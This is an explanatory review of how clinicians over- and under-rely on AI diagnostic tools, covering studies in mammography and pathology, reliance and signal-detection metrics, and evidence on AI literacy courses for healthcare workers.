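# Training Clinicians to Calibrate Their Trust in AI Tools: General AI Literacy and Tool-Specific Instruction

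## Why clinicians accept wrong AI advice, and what calibrated trust means

Clinicians now work with AI tools that mark suspicious areas on scans, grade tissue samples and suggest diagnoses. The tools are sometimes wrong, and clinicians have to judge when. Training in calibrated trust aims to improve that judgement through general courses on how AI works and fails, instruction on a specific tool, practice on cases where the tool errs, and feedback during daily work. Much of the theory comes from aviation and process control, where psychologists studied people working with imperfect automation long before hospitals bought AI.

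Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists from French hospitals to grade 115 slides twice, once alone and once with an AI model that proposed a grade. One slide, from a biopsy of the larynx, held an invasive carcinoma beneath a normal surface layer, an unusual presentation. The model proposed a less serious grade, with a low confidence score. A pathologist who had recognised the cancer when reading alone missed it when the model's grade was on the screen.

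### Bias, complacency, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows a wrong recommendation, as the pathologist did in accepting too mild a grade. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem, such as a lung nodule, because the system did not flag it.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. A complacent clinician stops looking at the evidence, whereas one with automation bias may look at it and still accept the system's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

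Trust is also distinct from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which here means whether the clinician accepts or rejects the AI's advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a doctor who has little trust in a tool may accept its output because disagreeing requires a written justification. A course may therefore change what clinicians say about AI on a questionnaire without changing their decisions.

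Clinicians over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both and calls under-reliance algorithmic aversion. Both occurred among the French pathologists, who failed to diagnose carcinoma in 35 readings even with the model's help. The model was also wrong in 19 of these. In another 15, it had correctly proposed carcinoma, mostly with high confidence, but the pathologists chose a lower grade.

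### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that accepting advice saves effort. Reading a scan or listing possible diagnoses takes work, and a ready answer lets the clinician stop early. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious diseases consultation, draws on aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or think hard about the information they already have.

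The wish to save effort does not fully explain why clinicians accept wrong AI advice. Pesapane and colleagues deliberately falsified some of the AI output they gave to radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the false output in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they read the images before seeing the AI output, they still switched to its wrong answer in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). A wish to avoid the work of reading can hardly explain those switches, because the radiologists had already done that work.

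Clinicians may also accept wrong advice because they believe the machine knows more than they do. Some direct evidence comes from radiology residents who reread mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed only their confidence in the diagnosis did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Those who changed the diagnostic category had more varied reasons, and sometimes the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suspect that young pathologists may similarly treat an algorithm they do not understand as an authority they cannot question.

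It is doubtful that this authority is specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If clinicians defer to advice in general, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem.

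Clinicians may also accept wrong AI advice because they feel they share responsibility with the tool. People in groups often put in less effort when they believe someone else is doing the same job, and a clinician may see the tool as doing that job. The usual sales language encourages this. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, notes that AI support for mammography is often called a "second set of eyes". It is hard to separate this cause from effort-saving in experiments with one reader and one tool, because both would lead the reader to spend less time looking.

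The last proposed cause is competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. A radiologist who answers the telephone while working through a long list may pay less attention to the task that a tool already covers. Knowledge does little to relieve this pressure. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These conclusions are discouraging for any course, but they predate current clinical AI and rely heavily on experiments with pilots and process operators.

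### When checking less is reasonable

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who wrote that the label blames the operator for failing to detect signals when the fault may lie in poor system design. Nobody can watch everything, so a person who seldom checks a very reliable system may be dividing their attention sensibly. They will sometimes miss a failure, but a miss alone doesn't show that they were careless. To show complacency, an investigator first has to state how often an ideal observer would have checked, and then show that the operator checked less often.

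A small calculation shows how such an optimum might look in a clinic. Let *p* be the chance that the tool is wrong on a case, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *H* the harm that an uncaught error does, and *C* the cost of one check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a tool errs on 1 X-ray in 200 and a careful second look catches half of the errors. The clinician then needs 400 checks to catch one error, or 20 hours of work at three minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a missed cancer, but it clearly is not for a trivial finding. Now suppose the same tool errs on 1 in 10 of the X-rays taken at the bedside of very sick patients. The clinician then needs only 20 checks, or one hour of work, to catch one error. Because catching an error takes one-twentieth of the work, it makes sense to check the bedside X-rays more often, even though the same tool reads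 both groups.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is, both overall and for the kind of case at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. They also describe two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the tool's performance barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

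Specificity, meaning trust that matches a tool's accuracy on each type of case, matters a great deal in medicine. A tool might be right on 98% of standard X-rays but only 58% of bedside ones. If one X-ray in five is taken at the bedside, its overall accuracy is 90%. A clinician who trusts it at 90% everywhere has the right level of trust on average, but trusts it far too much on bedside X-rays and slightly too little on standard ones.

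Clinicians can seldom work out such figures for themselves. Sánchez describes how hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who later examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff had used it routinely without recognising this because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The need for someone to measure a tool's reliability and tell clinicians the result is one of the strongest arguments for training of some kind.

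### How large the effect is in clinicians

In the earlier benchmark study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

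| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. However, the gaps are too large to apply to a working clinic. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The comparison is also between wrong and right advice, so each gap includes any benefit from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

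Moray's objection applies here too. A system that errs on 12 cases in 40 would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the opening run of correct answers gave the radiologists good reason to overestimate the tool. The experiment therefore partly measured a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real commercial tool and tracked the readers' eyes. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the tool's prompts, which marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose a set on which the tool often failed. It missed the cancer in 14 cases, marked harmless areas in another 14, and was correct in the remaining 32.

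On the 14 cancers without a correct prompt, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On the 14 false alarms, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when unaided, but only two did so with AI, even though the screen displayed three prompts. The prompts' low scores of 35, 35 and 10 may have reassured the readers.

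The eye-tracking results suggest a slight change in how readers looked. On cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, their fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The fixation rate on missed cancers fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points. Perhaps readers often looked at the tumour but dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, which would be bias more than complacency.

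Everyone read unaided first and with AI second, so there is another possible explanation for the results. The readers may have become less willing to call women back by the second round, which would also have produced the observed fall in sensitivity and rise in specificity. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists further limits that the researchers acknowledged: a single vendor's software, few cases in which the tool correctly flagged nothing, and readers with little experience with AI.

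False alarms can still mislead less experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers assessed scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a brain artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Together with the NHS result, this suggests that experience protects better against a false mark than against a missing one, but both groups of readers were very small.

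Wrong automated readings have also affected patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

In the pathology study, the model prevented more missed carcinomas than it caused. Eight pathologists made 312 assisted readings of carcinoma slides. In five of these readings, spread over four slides, a pathologist missed a carcinoma that the model had also missed and that the same pathologist had diagnosed correctly when working alone. Overall, the pathologists missed carcinoma in 54 readings without the model and 35 with it, so sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 88.8%.

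The damaging errors came from pathologists with less relevant experience, which matters for training. All the carcinomas that the model and a pathologist both missed had a low confidence score, which measures how clearly the model's most likely grade outranked the second. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist without a head and neck specialty still accepted the model's benign or nearly benign grades. A specialist also missed the cancer, but rejected the model's low grade and chose a more serious one. All the pathologists had received a video tutorial and a written guide to the tool. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that such instruction is insufficient for less experienced pathologists, and propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence answers. Because there were so few errors and everyone received the tutorial, the study cannot show how much the instruction helped,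 if at all.

Large trials also suggest an overall benefit. In the Swedish MASAI trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Clinicians need training that helps them tell a tool's good advice from its bad advice, since merely making them suspicious of AI would put gains like this at risk.

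### Two kinds of training

General AI literacy is knowledge that applies to many AI systems. It includes how developers build and test them, how they typically fail, and how to question their output. Tool-specific instruction covers one system's purpose, its measured accuracy, and the patients and cases on which it does well or badly. Lee and See argue that trust in automation rests on information about its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A general course mostly teaches process for AI as a class, and clinicians can learn about a particular tool's performance only from instruction on that tool.

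A general lesson on AI might explain shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the disease in its training images. For example, many patients with a known pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a drain in the chest. A model trained on their X-rays can learn to recognise the drain, and may then miss untreated patients, who most need help. A clinician who understands this can ask whether any tool that marks pneumothorax on X-rays has the same fault, but still does not know whether a particular tool has it or how often it matters.

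The tool-specific lesson would give the figures. For example, the current version might find 95 of 100 large collapses on standard X-rays but only 60 of 100 small ones on bedside X-rays, and not look for rib fractures. A clinician who knows this can search every bedside X-ray for a small collapse as if the tool were absent, and can avoid taking a lack of rib findings as evidence that there is no fracture. However, the lesson doesn't cover the tool in the next department, and a software update can make its figures wrong.

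Many courses mix general AI literacy with tool-specific instruction. A session on a newly purchased tool may begin with an outline of how neural networks learn, and a general course may use a single product as its running example. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues point to programmes from North American radiology societies, including the RSNA's Imaging AI Certificate, that teach how AI models work and how they can bias a reader's judgement. France made a course on AI mandatory in 2023, but the course did not yet cover over-reliance when Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues wrote.

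## How to measure whether training has improved reliance

To find out whether clinicians now reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice, researchers have to test their decisions on cases where the researchers already know the correct answer. Testing what clinicians have learned, or asking how confident they feel and how much they trust the tool, is the easiest way to evaluate a course on AI, but doesn't show this.

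### Why quizzes and questionnaires are not enough

A radiologist may know that a tool is weaker on bedside X-rays and still accept its reading of the next one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish an accurate belief about how often an AI system is right from the judgment of whether to follow it in a particular case. A knowledge test measures, at best, the belief. A poor score is still informative, since clinicians who don't know a tool's weaknesses can hardly allow for them.

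Trust questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked about 200 lay participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. That group switched to correct advice more often (38.9% of the time against 29.6%, a statistically borderline difference), yet the two groups' trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

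Some evidence links trust ratings to decisions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 synthetic patients with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each one. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A trust rating may help predict how much advice a doctor will accept next. But high and low trust each led to more of a different kind of error, so researchers cannot tell from a change in trust after a course whether decisions improved.

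Confidence ratings can also mislead, because a course can make clinicians surer of their wrong decisions as well as their right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### What a behavioural test has to record

A behavioural test needs to record the clinician's answer before and after they see AI advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Without the initial answer, researchers cannot tell whether the clinician followed the AI or already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which the AI confirms what the person already thought, which leaves four outcomes: following right advice, rejecting right advice, following wrong advice and rejecting wrong advice.

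| Initial answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

One way to get the initial answer is to hold two sessions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed a colonoscopy experiment in which 21 endoscopists classified the growths in 504 video clips, first without AI advice and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The correct answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue. However, people change some answers on a second reading even without advice, and this kind of test counts those changes as reliance on the AI or resistance to it.

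The alternative is to ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice immediately afterwards and let them revise their answer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) object that people may anchor on the answer they have just given, and that in many real decisions nobody gives an independent answer before the AI's advice appears. How much this matters is unclear. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, laypeople predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were about as accurate as those who saw it from the start.

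Researchers can also compare clinicians who receive the AI's advice with a control group who do not, which avoids asking for an initial answer. Berger and colleagues use this method for several datasets. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. This method keeps the task closer to ordinary work, but it measures the group as a whole, so it cannot identify which clinicians changed their minds.

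### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the relative measures

The simplest measures use only the advice and the final answer:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that also use the person's initial answer. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would score 100% on both.

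Published figures need careful reading because researchers use the same names for different calculations. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, calculate over-reliance and under-reliance only from cases where the doctor initially disagreed with the AI. A doctor who independently makes the same mistake as the AI counts as over-relying under the simple definition, but their calculation excludes that case.

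Measures of how often people follow AI cannot replace these rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Either can rise because people accept more right advice or more wrong advice.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A clinician answers 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI tool that is right on 85 of them. Before training, the clinician accepts 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the correct one. The number of correct final answers is therefore

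85 × 0.95 + 15 × 0.40 = 80.75 + 6 = 86.75

One course only makes clinicians more suspicious of the tool. Afterwards, they accept 80% of its right advice and 35% of its wrong advice. Another course teaches clinicians to recognise the kinds of case on which the tool fails. After that course, they accept 93% of the right advice and the same 35% of the wrong advice.

To calculate the relative measures, suppose that the clinician working alone would be correct on 60 of the 85 cases where the AI is right and on 12 of the 15 where it is wrong, and never abandons an answer that the AI confirms. Before training, the clinician gives the AI's answer on 80.75 of the 85 cases. The clinician would have given that answer alone on 60 of them, so the advice corrected 20.75 of the 25 wrong answers, or 83%.

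| | Before training | After the suspicion course | After the discrimination course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Relative AI reliance | 83% | 32% | 76% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 81% | 81% |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 86.75 | 77.75 | 88.8 |

The suspicion course reduces the clinician's correct answers by nine, to fewer than the 85 they would get by accepting everything the tool proposed. The discrimination course adds about two correct answers. The two courses would appear equally successful in a trial that tested only wrong advice.

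Training can backfire like this in practice. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise that they hoped would help people rely on an AI system appropriately. Reliance fell instead, and the researchers suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it.

### Separating willingness from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, can help tell the two courses apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI output for errors, and Berger and colleagues apply it to people who take AI advice. The theory assumes that clinicians find some advice more convincing than other advice, and that right advice is more convincing on average. Each clinician has a personal threshold for how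 convincing advice must be and accepts any advice that passes it. Accepting right advice is called a hit, and accepting wrong advice is called a false alarm.

Training can move the threshold, so that the clinician accepts more or less advice of every kind. It can also help the clinician see a greater difference between right and wrong advice. Two formulas separate these effects:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

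*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, d-prime, measures discrimination between right and wrong advice, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, *c*, measures reluctance to accept advice, and is negative for people who tend to accept it.

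Before training, the invented clinician has a d-prime of 1.645 − 0.253, or about 1.39. The suspicion course lowers it slightly to 1.23 and the discrimination course raises it to 1.86, so only the discrimination course makes the clinician better at judging advice. Both courses make the clinician more reluctant to accept advice: *c* rises from −0.95 to −0.23 after the suspicion course and to −0.55 after the discrimination course.

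These values use all 100 cases. Berger and colleagues count only initial disagreements, which would give d-primes of about 0.95, 0.42 and 1.60. The order is the same, but researchers have to state which cases they used.

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, four of them medical, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates are very close to those of the invented clinician after the suspicion course. In the mammography experiments, by contrast, wrong suggestions had a strong influence. The difference may be partly because people are reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to. A course designer should therefore measure which error clinicians make with a given tool before deciding to warn them against over-reliance.

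A clinician with a well-placed threshold can still have a high over-reliance rate. For a clinician with a d-prime of 1.39 and a tool that is right 85% of the time, the threshold that yields the most correct answers has a *c* of about −1.25. With that threshold, the clinician would accept 97% of right advice and 71% of wrong advice, and get just over 87% of cases correct. The untrained clinician, who accepts 60% of wrong advice, is already slightly too sceptical by this standard. The best threshold would be different if, for example, a missed cancer did more harm than a false alarm.

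Guo and colleagues also object to judging each decision by its outcome. A clinician who follows advice that was very likely to be right has decided sensibly, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Part of any shortfall comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and the rest from accepting the wrong pieces of advice. They applied this method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants accepted too much advice, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which training people to tell good advice from bad should correct.

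### Comparison groups

Clinicians who do better after a course may have improved only because they had more practice with the cases or the tool. A trial therefore has to randomly assign clinicians to take the course or not, and give both groups the same test. If colleagues are likely to pass on what they learned, randomising whole departments is safer.

Even if trained clinicians do better with AI than untrained ones, the course may have worked by improving their own reading of scans. If both groups also read some cases without AI, researchers can see how much of the gain appears there too. A third group could spend the same number of hours on a course about the disease that leaves out AI. To compare general AI literacy with tool-specific instruction, a trial needs a group for each. Many studies don't even compare trained and untrained clinicians. In two trials in Pakistan, every physician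 had taken the AI course, so neither trial could show what the course added.

The test should use new cases, since clinicians may remember the answers to cases from their training. It should include both correct and incorrect AI advice. A second test some months later would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers can also record whether clinicians looked at the evidence needed to check the advice, as studies of process operators have done. This helps distinguish clinicians who checked the evidence and were still misled from those who never looked at it.

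A single clinician's score is imprecise. In the invented example, only 12 of the 100 cases count towards relative self-reliance. If the true rate is 50%, the score has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. More readings from the same few people would only partly solve this, because their habits may be unusual. A trial needs many clinicians, and its analysis must treat readings by the same person as related.

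### The problem with planted errors

Accurate tools make few errors, so researchers usually add more to the test. With a tool that errs on 1 case in 200, it would take 2,000 cases to collect ten errors. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but selected reviews for their study so that its advice was right on only half of them.

An inflated error rate can reverse a trial's result. Suppose the invented clinician's acceptance rates stay the same but the tool is now wrong on 50 of the 100 cases. The clinician gets 67.5 cases correct before the suspicion course and 72.5 after it. The course now seems to add five correct answers, although at the tool's real accuracy it leads to nine fewer. It will appear to help whenever more than 37.5% of the advice is wrong. In the mammography set that Taib and colleagues used, the output was faulty on 28 of 60 cases (47%), well above that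 level.

Very low error rates create the opposite problem. If the tool were wrong on 1 case in 200, even the discrimination course would lower the clinician's score, from about 94.7 to 92.9 out of 100, because the clinician would reject slightly more right advice, and this would outweigh the extra errors caught. The course could still be worthwhile if those errors were dangerous enough.

Researchers can partly correct for planted errors by reporting the over-reliance and under-reliance rates separately and recalculating accuracy at the tool's real error rate. But this assumes that clinicians would behave the same way if errors were rare, which is doubtful because a short test full of errors gives them little chance to become complacent.

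The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 laypeople diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with two AI tools. Each tool was wrong on half of the cases shown, but the researchers had trained one mostly on dengue, so it suggested that disease far too often. Relative AI reliance averaged 55% with the balanced tool and 12% with the biased one, while relative self-reliance averaged 58% and 75%. Recalculating the results for a lower error rate would not remove this difference. Trials should therefore use errors the real tool has made, in roughly the mix clinicians will meet.

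Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. Typical values from such studies may not apply to clinicians, although the formulas do.

### What reliance measures leave out

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task miss much of what makes a tool useful to clinicians. Real decisions are rarely a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice. A clinician may follow part of a treatment recommendation, or take an idea from it and do something else. This objection is strongest for LLMs, whose answers may contain several suggestions of varying quality.

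Clinicians may also use the tool differently in an experiment than on the ward. A clinician who considers a prediction carefully in a study might ignore it at work if it arrives after they have placed the order. The AI's task is also often only a small part of the clinician's. In a study, wrong advice counts as harmful if it changes the clinician's diagnosis, but in practice it might lead the clinician to order another test or an early follow-up visit that helps the patient. Some benefits have little to do with the decision, such as using an AI's explanation to discuss a case with a patient or colleague.

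Sivaraman and colleagues would keep reliance measures but recommend more realistic experiments, such as asking radiologists to write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient. For a tool that marks a scan as normal or abnormal, acceptance rates still show whether clinicians can tell its good advice from its bad, which is the main question about training. But the objection about follow-up tests applies to these tools too. A trial could record what clinicians ordered after each piece of wrong advice, and separately count the cancers that a repeat scan would have caught and those that nobody pursued.

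## General AI literacy courses and the trials of physicians who took them

Very few general AI literacy courses have been given a behavioural test of this kind. Teachers usually ask participants what they learned and how they now feel about AI. Three recent studies scored physicians' clinical decisions after a course, but none compared trained physicians with untrained ones who had the same AI. Their results are therefore better evidence about the effect of AI advice than about the effect of training.

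### What the courses teach

A general course usually starts with how a model learns. Developers give the model thousands of past cases with their answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output comes close to those answers. The model then applies what it learned to new patients. It can also reproduce mistakes in the original answers. If the answers came from radiologists' reports, for instance, the model has learned to predict what a radiologist would write, which is not always what the patient had.

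Lessons on biased data cover which patients those past cases came from. A model trained mainly on photographs of pale skin may miss melanomas on dark skin. This weakness will barely affect its overall accuracy if most of the test patients were pale too. A clinician who understands this will ask which patients the developers' data came from and check the output more carefully for patients unlike those.

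A model can also perform worse when it moves to a new hospital, where the scanners, the patients or the frequency of the disease may differ. A lower frequency alone makes a larger share of a tool's alerts wrong. Suppose a tool flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 20 of every 100 patients have the disease, it flags 18 of them and 8 healthy patients, so 69% of its alerts are right. In a general practice where only 2 of every 100 have the disease, it flags on average 1.8 sick patients and 9.8 healthy ones, so only 16% of its alerts are right. A general practitioner who relies on the specialist clinic's results will trust the alerts far too much.

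Courses on LLMs also cover invented facts and prompting, the skill of wording a request. An LLM generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible but false drug dose or journal reference. The false statement is worded as confidently as the true ones around it, so clinicians learn to check doses and references against an independent source. In prompting, a physician who asks only whether a breathless patient has a clot in the lung will get an answer about clots. Giving the full history and asking for several diagnoses, with the findings for and against each, produces an answer that is easier to check. Good prompts improve the advice, but a physician who writes them well may still miss the errors that remain.

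Some courses teach clinicians to appraise studies of AI. Participants learn to ask whether the developers tested the tool at a hospital that had supplied none of the training data, how the researchers established the correct answers, and whether they tested the tool alone or with clinicians using it. This is the part of general AI literacy closest to tool-specific instruction, because a clinician who can read such a study can look up the performance figures for a particular tool.

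*Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 evaluations of AI courses, with about 2,160 learners in ten countries, and records what share of the courses covered each topic.

| Topic | Share of courses |
|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | 67% |
| Limitations and risks | 48% |
| Ethics and law | 44% |
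| Safe clinical use, critical appraisal and evaluation | 33% |
| Theory of AI | 30% |
| Building a model with code | 22% |
| Preparing data | 19% |
| Governance and regulation | 11% |
| Reviewing existing AI tools | 7% |

About six courses taught people to build a model, and only two covered how to evaluate existing tools. These priorities seem reversed for teaching calibrated trust, since most clinicians will never build a model but many will have to decide whether to trust a model's output. The review's literature search ended in August 2024, so it includes few courses on LLMs.

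### How long the courses last and what they measure

Most of the courses were short. Woods and colleagues found that 44% lasted less than a week and that 30% were a single session. A course in Brazil was a one-hour lecture. Busy clinicians often drop out of longer courses. Of the 93 people who joined a 12-week online course in Germany, 28 finished it.

*AI-PACE*, a proposed framework for teaching AI in medical schools, warns that knowledge from a short, intensive course may fade without reinforcement. Its example is a three-day course for radiology residents, which raised their confidence and self-reported knowledge in the short term. But a longer course does not necessarily have a stronger evaluation. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* describes a 56-hour programme for hospital staff, spread over eight weeks. Its organisers evaluated it by surveying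 a single group before and after.

Woods and colleagues sorted the outcomes using the Kirkpatrick-Barr scale, which ranks the effects of training from whether people liked a course up to whether patients benefited. Nineteen studies reported learners' reactions and 21 reported changes in attitude, including confidence in their own skills. Only six tested knowledge or skills. Two reported changed behaviour at work, but this meant starting AI projects, doing research or going on to further study. No study measured a change in how an organisation worked or any benefit to patients, and Woods and colleagues classed none of the 27 as a randomised trial.

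Some of the attitudes that teachers count as success do not clearly indicate better-calibrated trust. Three studies reported that participants became more willing to use AI, and one reported that they became less concerned about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions. The participants presumably already held these attitudes, so enthusiasm may not have caused the missed errors. But a course that makes clinicians more enthusiastic about AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad could plausibly increase over-reliance.

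A few educators have begun to combine lessons with diagnostic work. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then completed a diagnostic exercise in a web application with a built-in chatbot. Such an exercise lets teachers see whether students apply what they learned in the lecture.

### A 90-minute course and a retest with GPT-4

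The largest study to score physicians' decisions after a course is *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (2026), by Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues. In it, 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries took a multiple-choice test on diagnosis, treatment and patient counselling. They then watched a recorded course of only an hour and a half and took a similar test, this time with GPT-4 available. One group answered a set of 25 questions first and a set of 23 second, and the other group did the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain the result.

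The lead author, who works at the online academy through which the physicians enrolled, wrote and presented the course. It covered the use of AI in diagnosis, treatment, prediction and triage, with brief segments on privacy and on setting up an account. It also included an instruction to examine an answer and the reasoning behind it before accepting the answer.

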